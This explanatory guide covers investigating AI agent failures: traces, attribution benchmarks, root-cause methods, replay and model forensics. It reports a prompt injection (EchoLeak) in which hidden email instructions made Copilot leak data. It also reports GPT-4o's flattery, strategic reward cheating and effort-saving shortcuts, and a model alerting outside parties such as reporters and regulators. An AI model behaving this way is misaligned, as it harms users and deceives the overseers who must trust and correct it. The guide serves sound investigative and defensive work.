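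Some higher agreement figures call for caution. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 between two people, but both started from a draft that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, which probably made their labels more alike. Huang and colleagues found that two models agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82, but two models can make the same mistake.

All these studies concern technical failures, so they don't predict how often two nurses or two returns managers would agree about a decision in their own field. A deployer can find out by having two of them label the same cases before it relies on either one's labels.

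Careful reading also takes time. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants averaged between six and a half and nine minutes per task, depending on the display, including time to think aloud and answer questions. *MASIF* (2026), which studies hidden failures in multi-agent systems, tells its coders to skim each trace, read it segment by segment, then spend another 5 to 10 minutes reviewing their own labels. At seven minutes each, reading 1% of 100,000 daily runs would take about 117 hours a day. Fifty runs would take just under six hours, so a returns manager might review 50 a week, some chosen at random and the rest from complaints and large refunds.

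Labellers also change their standards as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift and compares it to teachers revising their marking scheme after seeing more student work. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that participants added criteria about formatting and readability once they had seen a model's output. The paper does not settle whether such changes improve the standard or merely reflect the examples participants saw.

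A returns manager might check only the dates at first, but by the thirtieth case also expect the agent to ask whether the laptop was damaged. The verdicts on case 3 and case 30 would then be based on different criteria. The deployer should save and date each version of the criteria, link every verdict to a version, and have the manager judge a few early cases again at the end.

### How widely to open traces

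The argument for wide access is that more kinds of reader find more kinds of error. In the system Wu followed, for example, people caught most of the silent failures. Ezell and colleagues point out that when incident records stay inside a company, outsiders can't analyse them or hold the company responsible, and the company has little incentive to share what it finds.

Privacy is the most obvious reason to limit who can read a trace. A trace gathers data from several systems in one place, so an employee with no access to the order database could read customers' orders in the trace store. Traces also contain trade secrets. The retailer's instructions to its agent might include the signs of fraud to look for, and a dishonest reader could use them to avoid detection.

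Comments in a trace can create legal exposure. If a developer writes "we knew the old policy was still in the index", the other side in a lawsuit may obtain the comment. Reviewers should therefore record what they observed and avoid guessing about blame. After a serious failure, the deployer should ask a lawyer early whether legal privilege could protect parts of the investigation. Avoiding written findings would be a poor defence, because the trace would still exist and the company could not show that it had acted on it.

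Wide access can also turn an investigation into surveillance of staff. Approvers who expect a line manager to rank them by speed may start waiting a minute before they click. The retailer can show individual approvers' response times only to the person investigating a case and give managers a figure for the whole team.

In *Why Your AI Agent's Logs Aren't Earning Trust*, Kukreja (2026) warns that people who receive too much explanation stop reading and approve whatever they see. Her employer sells tools to developers, but she sensibly suggests showing the outcome first, then a short account, and the tool calls and reasoning only on request. Many employees can safely read masked case files and verdicts, but few need the full messages or the raw reasoning.

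### Providers, auditors and regulators

The model provider may need part of a trace if the model seems to have caused the fault. The deployer should send the identifier of the original request and the smallest example that still produces the fault, with invented data in place of customer data. Ezell and colleagues note that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets OpenAI find its own logs.

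An auditor should choose the sample, because a deployer could otherwise select runs that went well. The auditor needs read-only access, the hash codes from the outside copy and a list of the fields that the view masks. A regulator may have the power to demand more. Article 21 of the AI Act allows an authority that gives reasons to obtain a high-risk system's automatic logs from its provider. Article 58 of the GDPR allows a privacy authority to demand access to the personal data it needs for its work.

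### People affected by a decision

EU law gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision, but not to the trace itself. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. A person can ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

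The GDPR applies more widely, but mainly to decisions with serious effects that a company makes without human involvement. The person affected can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might meet this requirement by explaining how different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

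In a variant of the invented refund case, the agent refuses the refund. The retailer could write: "Our policy allows 14 days for electronics, and you asked for a refund 24 days after your laptop arrived. An AI agent compared the dates. If you had asked within 14 days, we would have paid." The refusal may not be serious enough to trigger either right, but the explanation takes little work and gives the customer something to dispute. The retailer should write it from the order and the policy, not from the agent's reasoning text.

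Customers can also request a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. This probably includes whatever the agent wrote about them in its reasoning, so a deployer should assume that a customer may read it.

### Independent investigators

After a serious incident, transcripts alone may not explain why a model behaved as it did. In July 2026 METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which sets out the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the main forms of access:

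- running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- reading complete transcripts or using the original environments to reconstruct the incident;
- interviewing staff;
- searching the training data with automated classifiers, for example to see how often similar incidents occurred during training.

METR asks for so much because investigators would need to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent deceived people, and whether it would have done worse in other circumstances. They would also ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned repair would remove the cause. For a deeper investigation, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and observe how the model's behaviour changes. This could take weeks or months,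 so METR also supports narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts.

METR writes for companies that train models. The retailer in the invented case could provide the transcripts, its scaffold and interviews with staff, but an investigator would have to go to the model provider for the training data or the model's internal parameters. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programmes for this, in which investigators work on the provider's premises or through a special interface that exposes some or all of the model's internals.

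So far such access depends largely on the companies' consent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and what reaches the public, and OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry into its own agents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports a proposal by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI for a US agency that could compel documents and testimony after serious incidents. They model it on the body that investigates plane crashes and suggest that the law protect certain confidential information.

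Anthropic has since gone further than a one-off inquiry by giving six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It may ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. A deployer could easily adopt the same rule for its own auditors, which would let readers judge how much the redactions matter.

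## Finding the step where the run went wrong

When a failure comes to light, the people with access to the trace will want to start reading it at once. They should first stop the harm and save the evidence. The full order is:

1. Stop further harm.
2. Freeze the trace and the versions in use.
3. Build a timeline from the trace and from independent system logs.
4. Mark where the trace and the logs disagree.
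5. Locate the failing step.

### Stopping the harm and freezing the evidence

The retailer in the invented refund case can limit the damage on day nine without knowing the cause. It could switch off the agent's access to the refund tool and have employees handle refunds, while the agent keeps answering questions. Lowering the €200 limit so that every refund needs approval would help less, because an approver who approved a €1,840 refund after 11 seconds would probably approve the next wrong refund too.

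Stopping an agent in the middle of a run can cause new harm. If the retailer stopped one after it paid the customer at step 8 but before it closed the ticket at step 9, an employee might find the open ticket and pay the customer again. Someone should list the unfinished runs and check each one against the payment system.

Besides placing the legal hold, the retailer should save both the versions the run used and those in use on the day of the alarm. In nine days a developer may have changed the agent's instructions or moved to a newer model. Someone who tries the same request on today's agent and gets the right answer could wrongly conclude that the first result was a fluke. The case file should also give the time of every emergency change, because runs before and after a change are not comparable.

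### A timeline from more than one source

The trace of a failed run can look like a success. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. They judged each run by the final state of the database, because a successful run and a failed one could end with the same polite hand-off to a human. They also asked a language model to judge the runs. It called 99% of them failures, and ranking the runs by its confidence separated failures from successes no better than chance.

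The timeline should therefore include records that the agent and its scaffold did not write. For the invented refund it could look like this:

| Time in the trace | Trace | Independent record | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:05 | Step 2: laptop delivered 24 days ago | Carrier: same delivery date | Yes |
| 10:42:07 | Step 3: search returns policy version 7 | Policy store: version 8 in force | No |
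| 10:42:14 | Step 5: refund tool refuses | Payment system: no payment | Yes |
| 10:42:20 | Step 6: request to the approver | Approval system: request received | Yes |
| 10:42:31 | Step 7: approver accepts | Approval system: accepted after 11 seconds | Yes |
| 10:42:34 | Step 8: refund tool pays | Payment system: one payment of €1,840 | Yes |

The investigator should match entries by order number or payment identifier and use the times only as a check, because clocks on different machines disagree. If the payment system's clock were 40 seconds slow, sorting by time would put the payment before the approval, and the retailer might look for a nonexistent way around its approval rule.

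A disagreement needs an explanation, but it doesn't always mark the failing step. The trace may be wrong, the other record may be wrong, or, as at step 3, both may be accurate and the agent may have worked from bad information. Finding out can take effort. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), people labelled failed runs of web-browsing agents and had to visit the websites themselves to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it.

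If the trace and the logs agree everywhere, the fault probably lies in how the model used correct information. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12. At step 16, a second agent compared it with another ranking and left out a film that was in the table. At step 19, the system answered that the rankings shared five films instead of six. No outside log would reveal that error, so someone has to compare each step's input with its output.

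### Three definitions of the failing step

Researchers define the failing step in at least three ways, and the choice can change the result of an investigation.

| Definition | Step in the invented refund case |
|---|---|
| The earliest error that ultimately causes the failure | 3 |
| A step whose correction would have saved the run | 3 or 7 |
| The step after which failure was inevitable | 8 |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) uses the first definition. Under that definition, the run went wrong at step 3, where the outdated policy entered it.

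Zhang and colleagues made the second definition precise. They call a mistake in a failed run decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step, assuming the earlier steps stayed the same and the later ones went well. Several steps can pass this test. In the refund case, the right policy at step 3 would have saved the run, and so would a refusal by the approver at step 7. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest such step, which here is step 3.

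Their definition is hard to apply here because it covers mistakes by agents, and the agent's search at step 3 was sensible. The fault was in the search results. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) treats a tool's output as part of the step that called the tool, which makes it clearer that the run went wrong at step 3.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses the third definition. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one, the second and third definitions are:

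```
decisive step     the earliest t for which
                  Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

inevitable step   the earliest t for which
                  Z = 1 for every possible continuation after t
```

The refund failed at step 8 under the third definition, because the approver could still have stopped the payment until the tool made it, if necessary by withdrawing the approval. But *Seeing the Whole Elephant* adds a rule for components whose job is to catch errors. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier accepts it two steps later, the rule assigns the failure to the verifier, because the system could have recovered until then. The same rule applied to a human approver would place the failure at step 7.

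These answers lead to different repairs. A retailer that picks step 3 will look at its policy store, while one that picks step 7 or 8 will look at its approvals. A developer usually needs the earliest error, and a compliance officer who wants to know which control failed needs the last chance to stop the failure. The case file should state the definition used, or two people may argue about the step without noticing that they are using different definitions.

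Sometimes no step made failure inevitable. Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed runs against a fresh database to find the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found one in 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. In most of the others, the agent had stopped or handed the task to a human while the goal could still be reached. If the retailer's agent wrongly refused a refund, the retailer could still pay it the next day, so no step in that run would have made failure inevitable.

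Even with an agreed definition, people disagree about which step went wrong, particularly in long runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports how closely people agreed when labelling 486 failed runs by hand. Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures can reasonably be attributed in more than one way. If so, some answers that benchmarks count as wrong are defensible. In the refund case, for example, a good investigator could defend choosing either step 3 or step 7.

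### The first benchmark for automated attribution

Reading traces takes a long time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In this approach, which they call automated failure attribution, a program takes the trace of a failed run and identifies the agent and the step responsible.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the task in 2025 with a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that need web searches, files and other tools. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their runs had at most 10 steps. The rest of the failures came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, with runs of 5 to 130 steps. Three experts on agents spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour each, and were at first unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

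The researchers tested three methods:

- **Whole log at once.** The model reads the entire log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Halving the log.** The model says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The tests mainly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the averages of tests in which the model had the correct answer to the original question and tests in which it didn't.

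| Method | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Halving the log | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent that caused the failure, because the model could compare what all the agents had done. But in short runs it was worse than guessing at finding the step where the run went wrong. The step-by-step method was best at finding that step, though it barely beat guessing in short runs. In runs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the step.

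Going step by step can miss the error, as the invented refund run shows. At step 3 the model would read a sensible search and a clear 30-day rule, so it would have no reason to stop there. Halving needs at most eight questions for a log of 130 steps, but one wrong answer early on permanently rules out the step where the run went wrong.

These figures are too old to show what current models can do, but one finding still matters to deployers. When the researchers counted which agent each method blamed across all the long runs, every method correctly identified the agent that failed most often, so a tool that is unreliable on a single run can still help show where failures cluster.

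### What an incomplete record hides

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not everything they had read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* examined the same 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably find the responsible step from such a log.

To measure how missing information affects the search for the failing step, researchers collected 220 new failures from three agent systems and recorded each step's full input, the tool results and the agents' configuration. They then removed parts of the record and asked a model-based investigator, which could look up individual steps, to find the failing one.

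| Record available | Right step |
|---|---|
| Everything | 30% |
| Without the system's configuration and design | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each step | 19% |
| Outputs only | 17% |

The investigator found the right step almost twice as often with the full record, which is the best evidence so far for saving the complete context at every step. When the investigator knew the correct result of the task, being able to rerun the agent from a suspect step raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Without that knowledge, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.6%.

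In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, early errors were much harder to find than late ones. Accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of the run and 52% for those in the last third. Late errors often have an obvious contradiction next to them, which early errors may lack. An investigator should therefore be wary when a tool identifies a step near the end as the cause.

### The best results in late 2026

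Newer methods do better for several reasons, including specialised training. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on more than 4,000 artificial failures written by a language model. The small model turns each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares the steps with one another and scores each one. On Who&When, it found the right step in 29.6% of short runs and 23.0% of long ones, taking under a second per short run.

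The large models have improved too. Zheng and colleagues tested 2026 models on Who&When using only a prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short runs, finding the right step in 52.4% of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on long runs, with 39.3%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs, in which case a single long run would change the score by 3.6 points.

The same study suggests that models' internal states contain more information about the failing step than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the internal states of small open-weight models as the models processed a trace. With Qwen 7B, the probe found the failing step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The comparison is not quite even, because only the probe was trained on labelled failures. The probe is also of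 little practical use to a deployer whose model runs on a provider's servers, because the deployer can't access the internal states.

Other researchers organise the trace before a model judges it. Deng and colleagues use a program that maps which earlier results each step used, picks out suspicious steps and follows their effects forward. A model then chooses the step that, if corrected, would most plausibly have let the run succeed. Luo and colleagues work backwards from the final answer, following hand-offs between agents and recurring values such as numbers or names. With GLM-5.3-Flash, their method found the right step in 46.7% of the Who&When runs, compared with 9.8% when the same model read the whole log at once.

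*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns from labelled failures, without using a language model, which words and fragments of text tend to mark the failing step.

| Method | Test data | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 runs | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 runs | 46.7% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When, the 126 short runs | 37.5% |
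| Duan and colleagues | 218 failures from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | 27.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps | 23.6% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 runs with planted errors | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 runs with planted errors | 90.9% |

The best of these methods finds the exact step in about half of naturally occurring failures, and in about a quarter of those from long runs. The 52.7% is the highest figure for the full Who&When set among these studies, though a few other studies from the same months may have matched or passed it.

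### Why planted errors are easier to find

The two highest scores come from Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark published in 2026. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, its makers took successful runs, planted an error in each and kept only the runs that then failed. This identifies the faulty step more reliably than human judgement does, because the planted error demonstrably changed the result.

Planted errors may also leave signs that natural ones don't. *BLADE* (2026) removed data that would have revealed where the errors were planted before running its tests. Duan and colleagues hid the content words in the traces, and their program still found the right step in 86.8% of cases, so it can't have relied mainly on understanding the mistake. When they tested it on agent software that wasn't in its training data, accuracy fell to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always naming the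 last step.

The same simple rule, always naming the last step, was also right 67% to 96% of the time in the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined. It scored so well because, when an agent merely gave up, the convention was to label the step where it gave up as the failure. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best simple rule. Deployers should ask vendors for the same figure, since 80% accuracy means little if the failing step is nearly always the last.

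### Sorting failures into types

Naming the type of failure helps a deployer see whether separate incidents are the same problem. The best-known scheme is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It has 14 failure types in three categories, derived from annotated traces of multi-agent systems.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores its instructions, repeats a step or doesn't know when to stop |
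| Coordination between agents | An agent withholds information or ignores what another agent told it |
| Verification | The system finishes too early or checks its result badly |

After several rounds of refining the definitions, the annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which is high for labels of this kind.

The invented refund fits MAST only partly. The hurried approval resembles a verification failure, although the approver was a person. The outdated policy is harder to place because MAST mostly describes what agents do, and this fault was in the data they received. A deployer can add a category for faulty sources, and should do so before it starts counting failures, or these cases will be scattered across the other categories.

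Programs are still poor at choosing the type of error unless they have been trained on similar labels. Who&When Pro has its own list of 18 types. Deng and colleagues' method picked the right one at most 41% of the time, even though it found the faulty step in about 80% of the same runs. Duan and colleagues reached 78.9% after training on labelled runs from that benchmark.

### Using attribution as a shortlist

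A deployer who acted on the first answer of a tool that is right half the time would make half of their repairs in the wrong place. The tools are more useful when they propose several steps for a person to check. Duan and colleagues' program had the right step among its top three in 77.8% of the short Who&When runs. Zhu and colleagues reached up to 64.8% on short runs and 35.1% on long ones.

Three candidates cover a good part of a nine-step run, so even a simple guess will often include the right step. Naming the first three steps of the short runs would have included it 51.6% of the time. The program still helps, but less than you would conclude from the 77.8% alone.

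Before relying on a tool, a deployer should measure how often it finds the failing step in the deployer's own failed runs. The deployer could take 50 past failures in which two people agreed on the failing step, run the tool on them and count how often its top three suggestions include that step. If they do in 35 cases, the success rate is 70%, with a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. The deployer should repeat the count after changing the agent or the tool, because Duan and colleagues' result on unfamiliar software shows how quickly accuracy can drop.

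The tool should receive the full trace and the correct outcome, if someone knows it. In the invented refund case, the input would include the 14-day limit on electronics. The reviewer should see the tool's explanation, like the agent's own reasoning, only after judging the candidates.

Suppose the tool proposes steps 3, 4 and 7 for the refund. The returns manager dismisses step 4 because the agent compared the dates correctly under the rule it had. She recognises the old limit at step 3 and sees at step 7 that the approver received only the agent's assurance. If the tool had proposed only steps 4, 5 and 6, she would have had to reject all three and go back to the timeline, where the only disagreement is at step 3. Once she has identified step 3, the investigator can ask why the search returned version 7.

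## Finding the causes behind the failing step

After finding the failing step, the investigator still has to find the root causes of the failure. In the invented refund case, correcting step 3 would have fixed that run, but the next late laptop return could lead to the same search and the same outdated policy. The investigator has to ask what made step 3 go wrong and why no later step stopped the payment.

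### Three types of cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three types. System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same across tasks. Contextual factors come from the situation in which the agent worked. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did with its inputs, and they fall into four groups.

| Type | What it covers | Possible cause of the invented refund |
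|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training and feedback data, learning methods, standing instructions, scaffold | The instructions never told the agent to check whether a policy was in force |
| Contextual factor | Definition of the task, tools, information | The search returned an outdated policy |
| Cognitive error: observation | Overlooking an input | The agent missed a date on the policy |
| Cognitive error: understanding | Misjudging what an input means | The agent did not treat the laptop as electronics |
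| Cognitive error: decision-making | Choosing the wrong goal or action | The agent put a quick settlement above the rule |
| Cognitive error: action execution | Carrying out an action badly | The agent refunded the wrong amount |

Each entry in the last column is a hypothesis the investigator has to check. For example, the payment record already rules out the wrong amount, since the retailer paid exactly what the customer asked for.

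Ezell and colleagues draw on accident investigation, including aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), and treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. The agent's cognitive error is the cause closest to the harm, but system and contextual factors produce it, so an investigator who finds the error still has to look for those factors. Ezell and colleagues use cognitive terms to suggest hypotheses and do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

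Their main example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers showed that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and make Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could name a cause of each type:

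- The scaffold did not filter out the malicious input or stop the harmful output (system).
- An attacker had placed instructions in an inbox that Copilot could read (contextual).
- The model either failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway (cognitive).

Public information was not enough to determine which of the two cognitive errors had occurred. To find out, investigators would need logs of the email and the prompts built from it, along with the model's reasoning text. They would also need the change log of Copilot's defences to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

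A failure can also have several causes that act together. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI thought the cause might have been a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. An investigator who tested those changes one at a time could have found nothing wrong with any of them.

The framework is a good checklist for the agent and its surroundings, but it has no separate category for the people who supervise the agent, whereas HFACS has a level for supervision. An analysis that used only the three types could easily leave out the approver's 11 seconds in the invented refund case, so a deployer should add a fourth type for human oversight.

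### The five whys and CAST

A list of types does not tell an investigator how to get from one cause to the next. The simplest method for that is the "five whys", which Toyota made popular in its factories. The investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why about the answer, and continues until the answer is something the company can change. For the invented refund, the questions might go like this:

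1. Why did the retailer pay? The agent concluded that the return was in time.
2. Why? It had received a 30-day rule.
3. Why? The search returned version 7 of the policy.
4. Why? Version 7 may still have been in the search index.
5. Why? Publishing version 8 may not have removed it.

The method takes a few minutes and needs no training, but it tends to miss some causes because each question gets only one answer. This chain of questions never reaches the approver. If the investigator had started with "Why did nobody stop the payment?", the chain would have led to the approval process and might have missed the search index. The answers also depend on what the participants know, and the last two here are guesses until someone checks the index.

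CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a method by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, begins with a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. The investigator then asks what each controller was supposed to prevent, what information it had, and why its action made sense at the time. In the refund case, the approver controls the agent's large payments. The diagram would show that the approver's information about a payment came from the agent requesting it, which is a weakness even when the agent is right.

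CAST is much better than the five whys at finding several causes, including organisational ones. It takes longer and can produce a long list of weaknesses without showing which made a difference in this run. It also does little to explain why a model responded to a particular text as it did. A deployer could reasonably use the five whys for small errors and CAST only for failures that passed through several controls.

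### Replay as a test of a suspected cause

All these methods identify possible causes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished trace isn't enough to confirm a cause, because a reader can't distinguish what caused the failure from what merely occurred alongside it.

In one study of attacks on agents, the harmful content arrived through a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks. But 84.6% of the test tasks the researchers had labelled delivered the attack that way, so the 84.9% figure doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. Similarly, if 80% of a deployer's wrong refunds involve laptops, the deployer needs to know what share of all refunds involve laptops before concluding that laptops have something to do with the errors.

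Replay tests a suspected cause by changing it and running the agent again:

1. Restore the context and the state of the tools as they were at the suspect step.
2. Replace any tool that acts on the world with a stand-in, so that a replay can't pay anyone.
3. Run the agent from that point many times without changing anything.
4. Change one thing and run it the same number of times.
5. Compare how often the failure occurs in the two groups.

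An agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck, but people often skip the unchanged runs because they already know that the original run failed. Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this in *ReplayRCA*, using a simulated back office for an online retailer where agents handle refunds. They collected 78 failures on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. When they replayed the agent's own action five times for each failure, 16 of the 78 runs succeeded at least twice. If a developer had changed a line of the instructions, replayed one of those 16 runs once and seen it succeed, they could easily have credited the change.

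Canale and Soulis kept the 62 more stable failures and asked 13 language models to repair each one by replacing a single action. They then let the original agent continue five times from the replacement and five times from its own action, to measure how much the replacement raised the success rate. The best result was a gain of 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

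A successful repair doesn't prove that the investigator has found the original cause. Canale and Soulis note that an effective intervention may come later in the run than the earliest cause. In the invented refund case, a replay in which the agent cancelled its request to the approver would also prevent the payment, but it wouldn't show why the search returned version 7.

### What to change in a replay

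Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four ways of changing what the agent reads. The examples here are invented.

| Change | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | Put version 8 in place of version 7 | Does the failure disappear without the error? |
| Change the apparent source | Present the same policy as the customer's claim instead of a search result | Does it matter where the text seems to come from? |
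| Insert neutral text of the same length | Replace the customer's long complaint with a polite message of equal length | Did the content matter, or only the length? |
| Insert an error | Put version 7 into a run that correctly refused a refund | Is the error enough to cause the failure? |

Correcting an error and inserting one work well together. If replacing version 7 of the policy stops wrong payments and inserting it elsewhere produces them, there is strong evidence that the old version causes them.

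The apparent source of a text can greatly affect how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented identical wrong claims either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or its memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claim differed by 23 to 93 percentage points. A developer who pastes version 8 into the chat as a user's message has therefore changed both the rule and its source. The new text should go exactly where the old text was.

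Some changes create situations that could never have happened. If a developer changed the policy to a 14-day rule after the refund tool had paid, the agent's behaviour from then on would be hard to interpret. Changing the policy at step 3 avoids this, because the agent had only read things by then.

Researchers have begun to automate the method. The software in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns one step with the same model and measures how much the outcomes shift. When steps interact, it can also estimate how much each contributed. The paper tests it only on artificial examples with known causes. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a program that changes individual steps to find the smallest change that turns a failure into a success. In tests on mathematics, programming, web questions and medical browsing, it turned a substantial share of failed runs into successes. This result supports replay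 as a debugging tool, although a business process with human approvals is harder to restore to an earlier state than a mathematics problem.

### The limits of replay

**The model may no longer be available.** Providers withdraw old versions, and a replay on a newer model shows only what the newer model does. The deployer should run its replays soon after the alarm and check each response for the model version that produced it. Deployers that run open-weight models can avoid the problem by keeping a copy. If only a successor is available, the replay can still show whether the fault affects the current agent, but the deployer must not present it in the case file as a test of the original run.

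**The world has changed since the original run.** By day nine of the invented case, 33 days have passed since the laptop arrived. If the scaffold gives the agent that day's date during a replay, the agent will refuse the refund even under the old 30-day rule, and a developer might conclude that version 7 was harmless. The replay therefore has to use the recorded date and tool results. If the agent makes a call that the original run never made, there is no recorded result to return. The developer can then answer the call from a saved copy of the system, or stop the replay and count it separately. A language model could make up a plausible answer to keep the replay going, but that could introduce new errors.

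**A restored copy may differ from the original without anyone noticing.** Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls failed at random. When 5% of calls failed, 9 of the 24 restored snapshots continued differently from the original run, and this rose to 20 when the failure rate was 20%. Copies of the same snapshot always matched each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. The snapshots did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 matched the original.

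That test used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final results were the same in every case, so it doesn't show how often such differences would mislead an investigator. Still, checking for them takes little effort, so before changing anything, the developer should confirm that an unchanged replay gets the same tool results as the original run for the same calls.

Hosted models may not give exactly the same output twice, even at fixed settings, so replays have to compare failure rates between a group of runs with the suspected cause and a group without it. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. A cause that raises the failure rate from 5% to 90% will usually show up in 20 runs per group. To detect a rise from 40% to 60% with the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% significance level), a developer needs about 95 runs per group.

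### Telling a harmful intention from a mistake

Sometimes the suspected cause is the model's own aim. An agent that deletes a log to hide evidence needs a different repair from one that deletes it only to free disk space. A clear instruction may stop a confused model, but a model working against its user may try to get around the instruction. Researchers call the study of such cases model forensics.

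*Model Incrimination* describes a two-step method in which investigators read the reasoning text for possible explanations, then test them by changing the instructions or the environment. Since nobody can look up a model's true motive, the researchers accept an explanation only when independent experiments support it. Across six test environments, they concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because it had a real tendency to choose options that took less effort. They also found that cheating to earn a reward was strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones.

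Aditya and Gerson describe one such investigation in *Why Did My Model Do That*. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Its reasoning mentioned ethics, the law and the investors' interests, any of which could have motivated the warning. The researchers therefore removed these considerations from the files, one at a time and in combination.

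| Change to the files | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several possible motives removed together | About 3% |
| Surveillance replaced by harmless content | 0% |

Ethical concern had the largest effect, about three times that of any other single factor, but it was not the reason the model cited most often. The model warned a board of directors in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. If ethical concern were the only factor, these rates would probably have been more similar, so the recipient's financial stake seems to have mattered too.

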